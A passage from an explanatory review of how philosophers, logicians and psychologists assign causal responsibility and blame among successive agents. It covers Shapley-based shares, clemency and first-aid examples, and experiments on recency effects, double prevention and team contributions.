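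The agent who removes the last possibility of preventing a harm need not be the last to act. In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, three factories dump waste in turn, and the fish in a lake die if two factories dump in it. The first factory can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. If the first uses A and the second uses C, the third will kill fish whichever lake it uses. The second factory therefore removed the last possibility of saving all the fish, although the third acted after it.

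Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, tests the definition on a real case. In 1984, a Montana court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years for murder, and in 2014 his lawyer asked for clemency. Under the rules at the time, a Board could deny the request or recommend clemency, and the Governor could grant clemency only if the Board recommended it.

| What happens | Counterfactually responsible | Removed the last possibility | Responsible under Shi's repair |
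|---|---|---|---|
| The Board denies clemency and Beach stays in prison | Nobody | Board | Board |
| The Board recommends it, the Governor refuses and Beach stays in prison | Governor | Governor | Governor |
| The Board recommends it, the Governor grants it and Beach goes free | Board and Governor | Governor | Nobody |

When the Board denies clemency, it removes the last possibility of release. But it could not have secured Beach's release on its own, since the Governor might have refused. Achievement seeing-to-it therefore requires less than a real last opportunity.

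Shi's objection concerns the last row. By granting clemency, the Governor removes the last possibility that Beach will stay in prison, but does not guarantee his release, because the Board could have stopped it earlier. Shi makes the same point with a doctor who has a cure that is sure to work but leaves a dying patient untreated for six days, then treats her on the seventh, and she recovers. The treatment removes the last possibility of her death, but the doctor hardly deserves credit for ensuring that she lived, because she could have died on any of the first six days.

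Shi's repair adds the condition that the agent must have been able from the beginning to guarantee the outcome and kept that ability throughout. The doctor lost this ability by leaving the patient to chance, and the Governor never had it because the Board moved first.

The repaired definition works well for credit but less well for blame. Suppose again that Hank's override can only move the car away from pedestrians. At the start Hank could not have guaranteed the man's death, because John might have changed lanes. Hank is therefore not responsible for seeing to the death under this definition, although he watched the car approach the man and did nothing. Counterfactual responsibility still applies to him, which is a good reason to use both definitions. Shi and Naumov proved that neither can be expressed in terms of the other, and that together they leave no gaps when only two agents are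 involved.

Responsibility gaps can return when there are three agents. In December 2014 Montana legislators introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. If the Legislature had rejected the bill and the Board had then denied clemency, nobody would have been responsible under either definition. The Board could no longer have guaranteed from the start that Beach would stay in prison, since the Legislature might have passed the bill. This is a strange reason to excuse the Board, whose denial would have had the same effect as before.

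Shi and Naumov reply that someone can be responsible for the gap. The Legislature could have prevented it by passing the bill, and the Board could have prevented it by recommending clemency, which would have left the Governor responsible. They prove that repeating this step often enough always leads to a responsible agent. The House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted Beach clemency that November.

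### Shares of responsibility

None of these definitions measures how much each person contributed. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, measure this in two steps. They work out which groups could have prevented the harm, then divide responsibility among individuals with the Shapley value, a standard method for sharing the gains or costs of cooperation. If people join a group one by one, a person's share is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which that person's arrival makes the group able to prevent the harm. The shares normally add up to 1, so they would suit a court dividing damages better than Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility would.

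The result depends on what "could have prevented" means. In the strategic version, a group must have been able to guarantee a better outcome, given what its members knew. In the causal version, it is enough that the group would have prevented the harm by acting differently while everyone else kept to their plans. Baier and colleagues proved that the causal version matches the but-for test.

In one example, three people need first aid after a car accident, and four bystanders arrive in turn. Each bystander can help one victim. The first helps and the others do not, so two victims die. If the other three would not have helped under any circumstances, each of those three has a causal share of 1/3, because any two of them could have saved both victims.

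Now suppose the fourth bystander would have helped if the third had. The third could then have saved everyone by helping, since the fourth would have followed. The second and fourth could also have saved everyone by both helping.

| Order of joining | Who makes the group able to save everyone |
|---|---|
| Second, third, fourth | Third |
| Second, fourth, third | Fourth |
| Third, second, fourth | Third |
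| Third, fourth, second | Third |
| Fourth, second, third | Second |
| Fourth, third, second | Third |

The third bystander's share is 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each. The last actor's share is small because by their turn it was too late to save everyone.

A similar link between two people's acts can shift responsibility away from the last actor even when that person had full control. In another example, one guard loads a gun, a second declines to shoot, and a third shoots a prisoner dead. The third guard has the whole strategic share because he could have spared the prisoner. But with the same order of events, the first and third guards each have a causal share of 1/2 if the third would have held his fire had the first not loaded the gun.

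*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley shares to uncertain outcomes. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the chance of a crash if that group acts as it did and any other car does its best to avoid one.

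| Cars that act as they did | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| First only | 0.6 |
| Second only | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

Adding the first car raises the chance of a crash by 0.48 if it joins first and by 0.8 if it joins second. Its share is 0.64, the average of the two. The second car's share is 0.24, the average of 0.08 and 0.4. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a 0.12 risk would have remained even if both cars had braked. The first car counts as the main contributor because it was better able to stop.

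The same method can give John and Hank different shares. If the override always works and Hank would have left the car alone whatever John did, each man's share is 0.5. If the override instead fails 20 per cent of the time (an invented figure), John's share rises to 0.6 and Hank's falls to 0.4. Counterfactual responsibility changes much more sharply, because even a small chance of failure means that Hank could not have guaranteed the man's survival and so is no longer responsible at all.

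### What the accounts assume about other people

Definitions based on guarantees often disagree with those that measure contribution. The last column below uses the causal shares of Baier and colleagues.

| Case | Could have guaranteed a better outcome | Removed the last possibility | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uncle brakes in front of the lorry | Uncle | Uncle | Uncle 1 |
| John and Hank both fail to steer away | Hank | Hank | 1/2 each |
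| The third guard shoots only because the first loaded the gun | Third guard | Third guard | First and third guards 1/2 each |
| The Board denies clemency that the Governor would have granted | Nobody | Board | Board 1 |
| The fourth bystander would have followed the third | Nobody | Third bystander | Third 2/3, second and fourth 1/6 each |

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what other people would have done. Counterfactual responsibility takes into account the worst that others could have done, so the Board can always reply that the Governor might have refused. In the real case this would have been a poor excuse, because the Governor had publicly supported clemency. The causal shares are calculated on the assumption that other people would have followed their actual plans, while Mu and Najib assume that everyone else would have done their best to avoid the harm.

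Using people's actual plans seems the most natural choice, but it requires evidence about situations that never arose. If the Board denies clemency, for example, only the Governor can know what he would have decided. Shi and Naumov reject a related definition partly for this reason.

Formal accounts must also consider what the agent knew. Naumov and Tao give the example of Bob, who must draw one of two straws without knowing which is short. One of the straws would certainly give him the result he wants, but it would be unfair to hold him responsible for not choosing it. Theorists therefore usually hold an agent responsible only if the agent had a strategy that they could have known would work. Under this requirement, as with degree of blame, a secondary driver who was not watching the road might escape responsibility.

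Seeing-to-it is harder to adapt. A person who sprays an insect with poison, not knowing that it is already dead, did not bring about its death. But if two people secretly choose heads or tails and both choose heads, each of them ensured that at least one head would appear. Shi and Naumov show that both stories have the same tree, with the same gaps in knowledge, and conclude that no definition based only on the tree can give the right answer in both.

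### Combining cause and ability

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) begins with a problem for the Halpern-Pearl definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the poison in the wine is held fixed, the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, although the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

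Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by counting the facts held fixed as part of the explanation and requiring the whole explanation to be as small as possible. Changing the assassin's act alone is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not a cause. Here the assassin, who acts later, is the only cause because he could see and respond to what the bodyguard had done.

In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) separate cause from ability and then ask who meets both conditions. In their example, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink. A waiter serves it, and a guard who could have stopped this does nothing. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have.

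| Agents | Contributed by acting | Could have prevented it, given the others' plans | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

The combined definition picks out the killers, as most people would. But it excludes the waiter only because a killer was ready to serve the drink, not because she didn't know about the poison. The model cannot represent her ignorance because every agent in these games can see everything that has happened so far.

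For Karimian and colleagues, doing nothing is never an actual cause, so the guard does not count as one. For the same reason, Hank would not count as one, and neither would John if the modeller treated staying in his lane as a failure to act.

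## Experiments on the order of events

Ordinary people often treat an act as more of a cause just because it came last, which none of these formal accounts does. In a 1990 study, the psychologists Miller and Gunasegaram described a game in which two players each toss a coin, one after the other, and win a prize only if the coins match. *Rational Order Effects in Responsibility Attributions*, by Gerstenberg, Lagnado and colleagues, reports that when the coins did not match, 92 per cent of the study's participants thought the first player was more likely to blame the second than the other way round.

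The two players differ only in the order of their tosses. The pair would have won if either coin had landed the other way up, so both tosses were but-for causes of the loss. The second player knew which side the pair needed but could not make it come up. He or she therefore had no real opportunity to prevent the loss, so the last-opportunity principle does not apply.

The 92 per cent figure concerns what participants expected a player to do, and people can expect blame that they consider unfair. Another of Miller and Gunasegaram's studies came closer to measuring participants' own criticism. Participants played students who read an article and guessed which questions a teacher would set on it. When the questions did not match their guesses, they were less critical if the teacher had written the questions before they guessed rather than after. In a further study, participants who played teachers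 chose easier questions after the student had finished studying than before the student had started, presumably because they were more afraid of being blamed.

### Early causes in a chain

A preference for the later event is a recency effect, and a preference for the earlier one is a primacy effect. Wells, Taylor and Turtle found a primacy effect three years before the coin game. In their story, a man arrives late after a series of events, each causing the next. Participants rated the earliest event as a greater cause of his lateness than any other.

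The two results suggest that people pick the first event in a causal chain and the last event in an independent sequence. But N'Gbala and Branscombe showed in 1995 that people sometimes treat a later event in a causal chain as more important.

### Spellman's model

In *Crediting Causality*, the psychologist Barbara Spellman (1997) proposed one explanation for both effects. Under her crediting causality model, people consider how much each event changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened, and credit the event in proportion to that change. The table applies the model to the coin game and to a man who is late after three mishaps. The probabilities for the mishaps are invented.

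| Event | Probability of the bad outcome before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player's toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second player's toss | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| First mishap | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Second mishap | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Third mishap | 0.85 | 1 | 0.15 |

The first toss leaves the chance of losing at 50 per cent whichever way the coin lands, so the second toss gets all the causal credit. In a causal chain, the first event makes the later events likely, which leaves less uncertainty for them to remove.

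Spellman tested the model in four experiments with college students and found the predicted pattern in both chains and independent sequences. The order in which students learned about the events also affected their answers. She ruled out the explanation that people credit whichever event they can most easily imagine turning out differently, though she accepted that ease of imagining might influence how they estimate the probabilities.

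One experiment used a game show with two contestants, Allen and Barry. Barry got the easier of two tasks if Allen did his own task well, and the harder one if Allen did badly. The pair won if Barry succeeded. In one version, Barry had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at the easier task and a 10 per cent chance at the harder one. The table is based on the assumption that Allen was equally likely to do well or badly, which gives the pair an even chance of winning at the start.

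| What happens | Allen's effect on the chance of winning | Barry's effect on the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Allen does well and Barry succeeds | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Allen does well and Barry fails | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| Allen does badly and Barry fails | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Allen does badly and Barry succeeds | −0.4 | +0.9 |

Barry always acts last, but under the model he is the main cause only when he does something unexpected. Gerstenberg and colleagues report that participants' ratings closely followed such differences. On this account, the last actor often gets more credit or blame because the outcome is often still uncertain when they act.

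### Where the model fails

Gerstenberg and colleagues also found a result in Spellman's data that neither she nor later researchers had discussed. In some versions Barry was equally good at both tasks, so Allen's performance made no difference to the pair's chances. When Allen had done well, participants still rated his contribution to a win higher and his contribution to a loss lower. They seem to have judged both how well he played and what difference he made. Later experiments on teams tested this possibility directly.

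Pre-emption is a more serious problem for Spellman's model. In a 2003 study, David Mandel described a man who is poisoned and then dies in a car crash before the poison can kill him. Participants chose the crash as the cause of death. Under the model, the crash should get no credit, because the poison had already made his death certain and the crash did not change its probability. Other researchers have found that people prefer voluntary human acts to physical events as causes, even when both change the probability of the outcome by the same amount.

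The model also has trouble with overdetermination. In *Measuring and Modeling Confidence in Human Causal Judgment*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2021) gave stories to 3,020 people and analysed the answers of 2,902. In one story, Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes and wins a dollar. One version requires both a green ball from the left box and a blue ball from the right, while in the other either is enough. They varied the chance of each draw from 10 to 100 per cent and asked to what extent Joe had won because of one of the draws.

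They turned Spellman's idea into a formula that compares the chance of winning given the green ball with the chance of winning overall. If the chance of green is p and the chance of blue is q, the formulas are:

- Both balls necessary: q − pq = q(1 − p)
- Either ball enough: 1 − [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (1 − p)(1 − q)

Both formulas give the green ball less credit the more likely it was. This matched people's ratings when Joe needed both balls. When either was enough, ratings of the green ball tended to rise with its probability, and the correlation between the formula and the ratings was −0.04. Joe's two draws have no order, so this result counts against Spellman's measure of credit but is not direct evidence about recency.

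### Two necessary events and two sufficient ones

The philosopher Paul Henne and colleagues made the distinction between these two structures central to the study of order. Their five experiments, published in 2021, had 5,507 participants. When the outcome needed both events, participants tended to rate the later one as more of a cause, much as people say that the last basket, not the first, won a basketball game. When either event would have been enough, they tended to rate the earlier one higher. This reversal depends on how the events combine, so the contrast between chains and independent sequences cannot explain it.

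Spellman's original model can account for it. Suppose a team has two attempts at a basket, each with an even chance of success, and both succeed. If the team needs both baskets to win, the first raises its chance of winning from 0.25 to 0.5 and the second raises it to 1, so the later basket makes the bigger difference. If one basket is enough, the first raises the chance from 0.75 to 1 and the second makes no difference.

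Henne and colleagues also had evidence for a different explanation. Under both structures, participants tended to imagine the later event turning out differently, rather than the earlier one. The contrast between the two structures became weaker when the researchers told participants to imagine an alternative to the earlier event, and stronger when they told them to imagine an alternative to the later one. These instructions did not change the facts of the story or the chance of either event. Spellman could reply that imagining an alternative makes it seem more probable, but then her explanation would also depend on what people imagine.

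### Sampling imagined possibilities

Counterfactual sampling models describe how imagination could produce these effects. They assume that people imagine a range of ways in which things might have gone, and judge a cause by how the outcome varies across that range. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a measure of this kind, mainly to explain why people's views of what is normal affect their causal judgements. Other researchers call it the necessity-sufficiency model:

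Causal strength = (1 − p) × N + p × S

Here p is the proportion of imagined scenarios in which the event happens. N, the measure of necessity, is the proportion of scenarios without the event in which the outcome does not happen either. S, the measure of sufficiency, is the proportion of scenarios with the event in which the outcome happens.

Henne and colleagues also propose that people alter recent events more readily than earlier ones. In a hypothetical example, people might keep the earlier basket in 80 per cent of the scenarios they imagine and the later basket in 50 per cent.

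| Imagined scenario | Proportion of scenarios | Result if the team needs both | Result if one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both baskets | 0.4 | Win | Win |
| Earlier basket only | 0.4 | Loss | Win |
| Later basket only | 0.1 | Loss | Win |
| Neither basket | 0.1 | Loss | Loss |

If the team needs both baskets, removing either one always produces a loss, so N is 1 for both. The baskets differ in S. When the earlier basket goes in, the later one joins it half the time, so S is 0.5. When the later basket goes in, the earlier one is there 80 per cent of the time, so S is 0.8. If one basket is enough, S is 1 for both and they differ in N.

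| Rule for winning | Earlier basket | Later basket |
|---|---|---|
| The team needs both | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 |
| One is enough | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6 |

A single assumption about imagination therefore produces a recency effect when the team needed both baskets and a primacy effect when one was enough. In the first case, people who imagine the later shot missing see the team lose, so the later basket looks decisive. In the second, they usually see the team win anyway with the earlier basket.

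The gap in each row is 0.3, the difference between the two rates of 0.8 and 0.5. If an instruction to think about the earlier basket lowered its rate from 0.8 to 0.6, both gaps would shrink to 0.1. Henne and colleagues observed this kind of weakening. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the first toss in the coin game and 0.8 for the second.

The table uses the formula as O'Neill and colleagues state it. Icard and colleagues also wanted a measure in which, when either event is enough, the rating of one does not depend on how normal the other is. The formula meets this requirement if people testing necessity leave the other event as it actually was. N is then 0 for both baskets when one is enough, and their strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, so the primacy effect remains.

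### A rival measure

The psychologists Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas use the same imagined scenarios but measure causal strength as a correlation. An event is a strong cause if, across those scenarios, the outcome tends to happen when the event happens and not when it doesn't. With rates of 80 and 50 per cent, the two measures give these results:

| Case | Necessity-sufficiency: earlier event | Necessity-sufficiency: later event | Correlation: earlier event | Correlation: later event |
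|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both baskets necessary | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| One basket enough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Coin game | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

In every row, the measures predict that people will favour the same event, so these order effects cannot show which measure is better. The results for draws from two boxes are mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found that Quillien and Lucas's measure matched causal ratings best, with correlations of 0.88 when both balls were necessary and 0.74 when either was enough. They also asked participants how confident they were in each rating, and only the necessity-sufficiency model predicted confidence under both structures.

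More complicated systems are difficult for all current models. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026) taught 47 students how four hormones affected one another in mice. Each hormone usually, but not always, produced its effect. The students then judged what had caused particular mice to have or lack one of the hormones, and what would have happened if another hormone had been different. A model based on Quillien and Lucas's measure was one of the two that fitted best, but no model predicted the full range of answers.

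The sampling explanation of order also does not explain why people more readily imagine recent events happening differently. It assumes that they do, and several experiments support this assumption.

### Recent causes and sudden ones

Outside the laboratory, later events often differ from earlier ones in more than their timing. A pipe bursting just before a flood is both more recent and more sudden than a leak that began years earlier. Cheung, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning about Gradual and Abrupt Events*, gave 109 people stories in which a gradual cause and an abrupt one both contributed to an outcome, and the abrupt cause came closer to the outcome.

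When the outcome was environmental damage, participants rated the abrupt cause higher than the gradual one, at 5.45 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale. They also rated abrupt causes higher in stories about money, but they rated gradual causes higher in stories about physical health. In one of the health stories, a woman's fitness improved after months of running and a demanding week-long hike. In stories where health improved, gradual causes averaged 6.00 and abrupt ones 4.21. Ratings did not clearly differ in stories about mental health.

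A second study varied which cause came later, and it suggested that closeness in time might explain the preference for abrupt causes. The health stories suggest that recency is not a general law. People know that a week's exercise does less for fitness than months of training, and this knowledge can outweigh the order of events.

### The dispute over double prevention

Order has also become important in a dispute about whether people have more than one concept of causation. The dispute concerns double prevention, in which one event prevents another that would have prevented the outcome. Destroying the tug's life preserver can be an example, since the preserver might have saved the crewman.

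In such cases the event that starts the harm and the event that removes the protection can both be but-for causes, yet people tend to rate the event that starts the harm much higher. Henne and O'Neill (2022) confirmed this difference in *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals*. Causal pluralists, including the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, have explained it by saying that people have two concepts of causation, one about whether the outcome depended on an event and the other about whether the event physically produced it. For example, if someone knocks over a person who is about to catch a ball, and the ball then breaks a window, the break depends on both the throw and the knock, but only the throw physically produces it.

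Thanawala and Erb (2024) challenged this explanation in *Revisiting causal pluralism* by changing the order of events. In their story, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt. Brad turns on a scanner that would block the package because it lacks a label. Clara disconnects the scanner, and the package reaches its destination. Participants' preference between Anna and Clara depended on the order in which the characters acted.

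| Order of acts | Whom participants rated as more of a cause |
|---|---|
| Brad, Anna, Clara | Clara |
| Anna, Brad, Clara | Clara |
| Brad, Clara, Anna | Anna |
| Anna, Clara, Brad | Anna |

A general preference for later acts would explain the first three rows but not the last, in which Clara acts after Anna and still gets the lower rating. Thanawala and Erb concluded that people attend to the process by which events unfold. Thanawala and Erb also argued that counterfactual theories could not explain the ratings, because participants overwhelmingly agreed that the package would not have arrived without Anna, even when they had given her a low rating.

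Quillien, O'Neill and Henne (2025), in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, replied that a sampling model could reproduce all four preferences. In their model, people either leave an event as it was or imagine it afresh, using a background probability that the event would happen. If s is the probability of leaving the event alone, it occurs in an imagined scenario with probability

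s + (1 − s) × background probability

Quillien and colleagues estimated s from the data, without assuming that it would be lower for later events. The best estimates were 0.92 for the first event, 0.71 for the second and 0.17 for the third. The background probabilities were 0.87 for Anna's act, 0.68 for Clara's and 0.09 for Brad's.

Suppose the order is Brad, Anna, Clara. The model nearly always keeps Brad's and Anna's acts, so the scanner is usually on and the package usually on the belt. Clara's act varies most, and when it is missing, the scanner usually blocks the package. With these estimates, the correlation with the package's arrival is about 0.88 for Clara's act and 0.32 for Anna's.

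When the order is Anna, Clara, Brad, the model often simulates cases in which Brad never turns the scanner on. In those cases, the package arrives whether or not Clara disconnects the scanner, but it still cannot arrive unless Anna puts it on the belt. The correlation falls to about 0.39 for Clara and rises to 0.56 for Anna. Brad's position in the sequence therefore affects how much credit Clara gets.

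This also answers the objection about Anna. People may give a low rating to an event that was necessary for an outcome if they can easily imagine the event happening without the outcome. In the first order, people easily imagine Anna sending the package and the scanner blocking it.

The evidence for the model is good but not decisive. Its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a rival model that simply added credit for later acts. On a stricter comparison that penalises unnecessary complexity, its advantage over the rival was only about 1.5 standard errors. However, the rival predicted the wrong preference when Brad acted last.

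The explanation of that case also relies on a low background probability for Brad's act, and that probability came from the same ratings the model was meant to explain. Quillien and colleagues suggest that people imagine the shipping system working as intended, with packages getting through, but they had not tested this.

A related experiment in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025) supports the general idea. In the story it used, Mike knocks a bottle in a bar, Jack tries to catch it and Peter pushes Jack out of the way. The researchers varied how easily Jack could have caught the bottle. Ratings ran from 0 to 1.

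| Jack's chances | Mike's rating | Peter's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Jack is a skilled juggler and the bottle is within easy reach | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Jack is slow and can barely reach the bottle | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Jack never touched the bottle in either version, so the change is hard to explain without considering what he might have done. A second experiment, with 2,086 participants and five new stories, also found an average shift in the predicted direction, but the results varied greatly between stories.

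The two sides were fairly close by the end of the exchange. Thanawala and Erb had already suggested that the order of acts might guide which possibilities people consider. They also thought people might not regard the scanner as a threat if Clara disconnected it before the package was on the belt. Quillien and colleagues accept this as a plausible alternative. Their own model concerns how readily people imagine each event happening differently, whereas Thanawala and Erb's suggestion concerns whether people see the scanner as able to stop the package at all. Neither explanation requires two separate concepts of causation.

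### From causal ratings to blame

In most of these experiments, participants judged who or what caused an outcome rather than who was to blame, and some outcomes, such as the delivery of a package, gave no reason to blame anyone. But people often base blame on causation. In *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (Mandel, 2009), ratings of causal impact predicted how much people blamed each person, while ratings of control and foreseeability did not. So if the order of events affects whom people see as the cause, it may also affect whom they blame.

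However, according to *Culpable Control and Counterfactual Reasoning in the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, Buckingham and colleagues, 2008), knowing that a harm could easily have been avoided does not by itself predict blame.

The order in which a story is told can also affect blame. *The blame game* reports experiments in which people put more blame on the agent whose action was mentioned first than on the one whose action was mentioned last, regardless of who had acted first. When a story follows the order of events, this tendency would increase blame for the earlier agent and could hide a recency effect. Experiments on the order of events should therefore vary the order of telling independently.

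The sampling models predict that people will see Hank's failure to steer away as more of a cause than John's, provided that people judge omissions as they judged the actions in these experiments. The pedestrian died only because both men failed to steer away, so the case has the same structure as a game in which the team needs both baskets. But Hank also saw what John had done and could have corrected it. If people blamed Hank more, they might be responding to his position in the sequence, his knowledge or his control.

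In the coin game, the second player had no control over how the coin landed, yet most participants still expected that player to get the blame. This is evidence that people can be blamed for acting last even when they had no real opportunity to prevent the outcome, but it gives no reason to think the blame is fair. Experiments in which the outcome is sometimes settled before the last person acts, as in the earlier voting example, can show how much having a real opportunity adds to the blame.

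## Experiments on teams whose members contribute in turn

In most stories about successive events, the later event differs from the earlier one in more than its timing, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Team games avoid both problems. If three athletes each score between 0 and 10 and the team's result depends on the total, a 4 is worth the same whoever scores it. An experimenter can then hold the last athlete's score constant and vary whether it could still affect the result, or always have her go last and vary her score.

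### Three athletes and fifteen points

In *When contributions make a difference*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked 41 people to judge 32 national teams trying to qualify for the Olympics in an invented sport. Each team's three athletes performed one after another, and the later ones knew the earlier scores. A team needed 15 points to qualify, and extra points had no value.

After each score, participants rated the team's chance of qualifying. They then gave each athlete 0 to 10 points of credit if the team had qualified, or blame if it had not. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so a participant could blame all three athletes fully.

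| First two scores | What the last athlete needs | Total if she scores 4 | Total if she scores 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 13, which is impossible | 6 (loss) | 10 (loss) |
| 4 and 2 | 9 | 10 (loss) | 14 (loss) |
| 5 and 6 | 4 | 15 (win) | 19 (win) |
| 7 and 9 | Nothing | 20 (win) | 24 (win) |

Suppose an athlete scores 4 and her team loses. If her two team-mates scored 1 each, the team would have lost even if she had scored a perfect 10. If they scored 4 and 2, a 9 from her would have been enough to win.

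On average, participants gave the last athlete 0.91 points less blame when the loss was already certain, and 2.95 points less credit when the win was already certain. But even when no score could have saved the team, they still blamed her more for a low score than for a high one. They also gave her more credit for a high score when the team had already qualified.

Some of the reduction might have come from participants comparing her with her team-mates, since a score of 4 looks good beside two scores of 1. Gerstenberg and Lagnado therefore included eight teams in which all three athletes had the same score.

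| Score of every athlete | Result before the last turn | Last athlete's rating compared with her team-mates' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Certain loss | 1.97 points less blame |
| 3 or 4 | Still open; the team then lost | 0.11 points more blame |
| 6 or 7 | Still open; the team then won | 0.71 points less credit |
| 8 or 9 | Certain win | 2.79 points less credit |

The results for teams that scored 3s or 4s are a problem for the last-opportunity principle. The last athlete could still have saved the team and failed to, yet participants blamed her hardly more than the other athletes.

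Spellman's model, which ties causal credit to changes in probability, also seems to predict more blame for the last athlete. In the losses where the team could still qualify before the last turn, participants put its chance of qualifying at that point at about 26 per cent. If the team started with an even chance, the first two athletes together lowered it by about 24 percentage points, and the last athlete lowered it by the remaining 26.

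This result differs sharply from that of the coin game, in which 92 per cent of participants expected the second player to get more of the blame. The questions may explain part of the difference, because asking which of two players is more likely to blame the other can turn a slight preference into a large majority, whereas separate ratings show how slight the preference is.

### What the last athlete knew

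In a second experiment, Gerstenberg and Lagnado showed the same scores to 78 new participants but told them that the athletes did not know one another's scores. They told 56 of the participants that the athletes performed at the same time, and the other 22 that the athletes performed one after another.

The reduction almost disappeared. When the result was certain, the last athlete's blame was only 0.23 points lower and her credit 0.40 points lower. When all three athletes had the same score, her ratings did not differ significantly from her team-mates'. Whether the athletes performed together or in turn made no detectable difference, although a group of only 22 people could have been too small to show one.

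The experiment separates having no opportunity from knowing that one has none. When the athletes took turns and the first two scored 1 each, the last could not save the team, whether or not she knew it. Under the last-opportunity principle, blame would shift away from her in both cases, but participants were much more lenient toward an athlete who knew she could not save the team.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that participants drew conclusions about effort and ability. An athlete who knows that her team has lost may stop trying, so a low score is weak evidence of how well she could have done. A high score shows that she could have helped a team that still had a chance. Gerstenberg and Lagnado therefore propose extending Spellman's model so that a contribution also counts if it would have made a difference in similar situations. They think this is reasonable, partly because blame and credit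 can motivate people to do better next time.

This explanation works better for blame than for credit. An athlete who scores 9 after her team has qualified has plainly not given up, yet participants gave such athletes much less credit than they gave their team-mates. Participants may have thought it easier to perform well without pressure, but the experiments did not test this.

Gerstenberg and Lagnado also could not rule out the simpler explanation that people start from an athlete's score and then adjust it for the circumstances. Pass-or-fail tasks offer a better test because everyone who fails has performed equally badly.

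### Substitutes and complements

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) used tasks of this kind in *Finding fault*. In their first experiment, 83 students read about a cooking show in which four chefs prepare a meal. Chefs A and B each make a starter, and chefs C and D make the main dish and the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter are successful.

A and B are substitutes, because one good starter makes the other unnecessary. A and C are complements, because A's success helps the team only if C succeeds too. The story did not specify the order in which the chefs cooked, so the experiment concerns how contributions combine, not who acted last.

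The design tests Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which falls as more changes are needed to make someone pivotal. The rival idea is that people who fail share a fixed amount of blame. In an earlier 2010 experiment, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a complex figure. The result supported degree of responsibility, but all the players had the same role, so shared blame could explain much of it.

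A second experiment, with 61 students, kept the structure of the cooking show but replaced the dishes with a game of clicking on a moving dot. It also added a case in which C and D both succeeded. The team lost in every case below.

| Who succeeded | A's degree of responsibility | A's share if those who failed split the blame | A's blame, cooking show (1–7) | A's blame, dot game (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
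| Nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 1 | 1/2 | Not tested | 6.95 |

When B succeeded, participants blamed A less, although fewer people were left to share the blame. This is strong evidence against the idea that people divide up a fixed amount of blame. Participants also blamed A a good deal when A was not pivotal, so they were not just applying the but-for test.

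Degree of responsibility predicts the direction of most of these differences, but not their size. It triples from the case where everyone failed to the case where C and D succeeded, but the average rating in the dot game rose by only about a fifth. It also rises when only C succeeds, but the ratings did not change significantly in that case.

Another failure led to a revision of the formula. When all four players failed, each had a degree of responsibility of 1/3, but participants blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues noticed that there is only one minimal way to make A pivotal, which is to imagine both C and D succeeding. There are two ways to make C pivotal: D and A could have succeeded, or D and B. They proposed combining these routes:

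N = 1 / (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

Responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Each n is the number of changes along one route, leaving out routes that contain unnecessary changes. If the person is already pivotal, N is 0. For C, N is 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, so C's responsibility is 1/2. A has one route of two changes, so A's responsibility stays at 1/3.

They tested the revision on 40 Americans with a new team, which won if D succeeded and either C or both A and B did too. These are the results when everyone failed:

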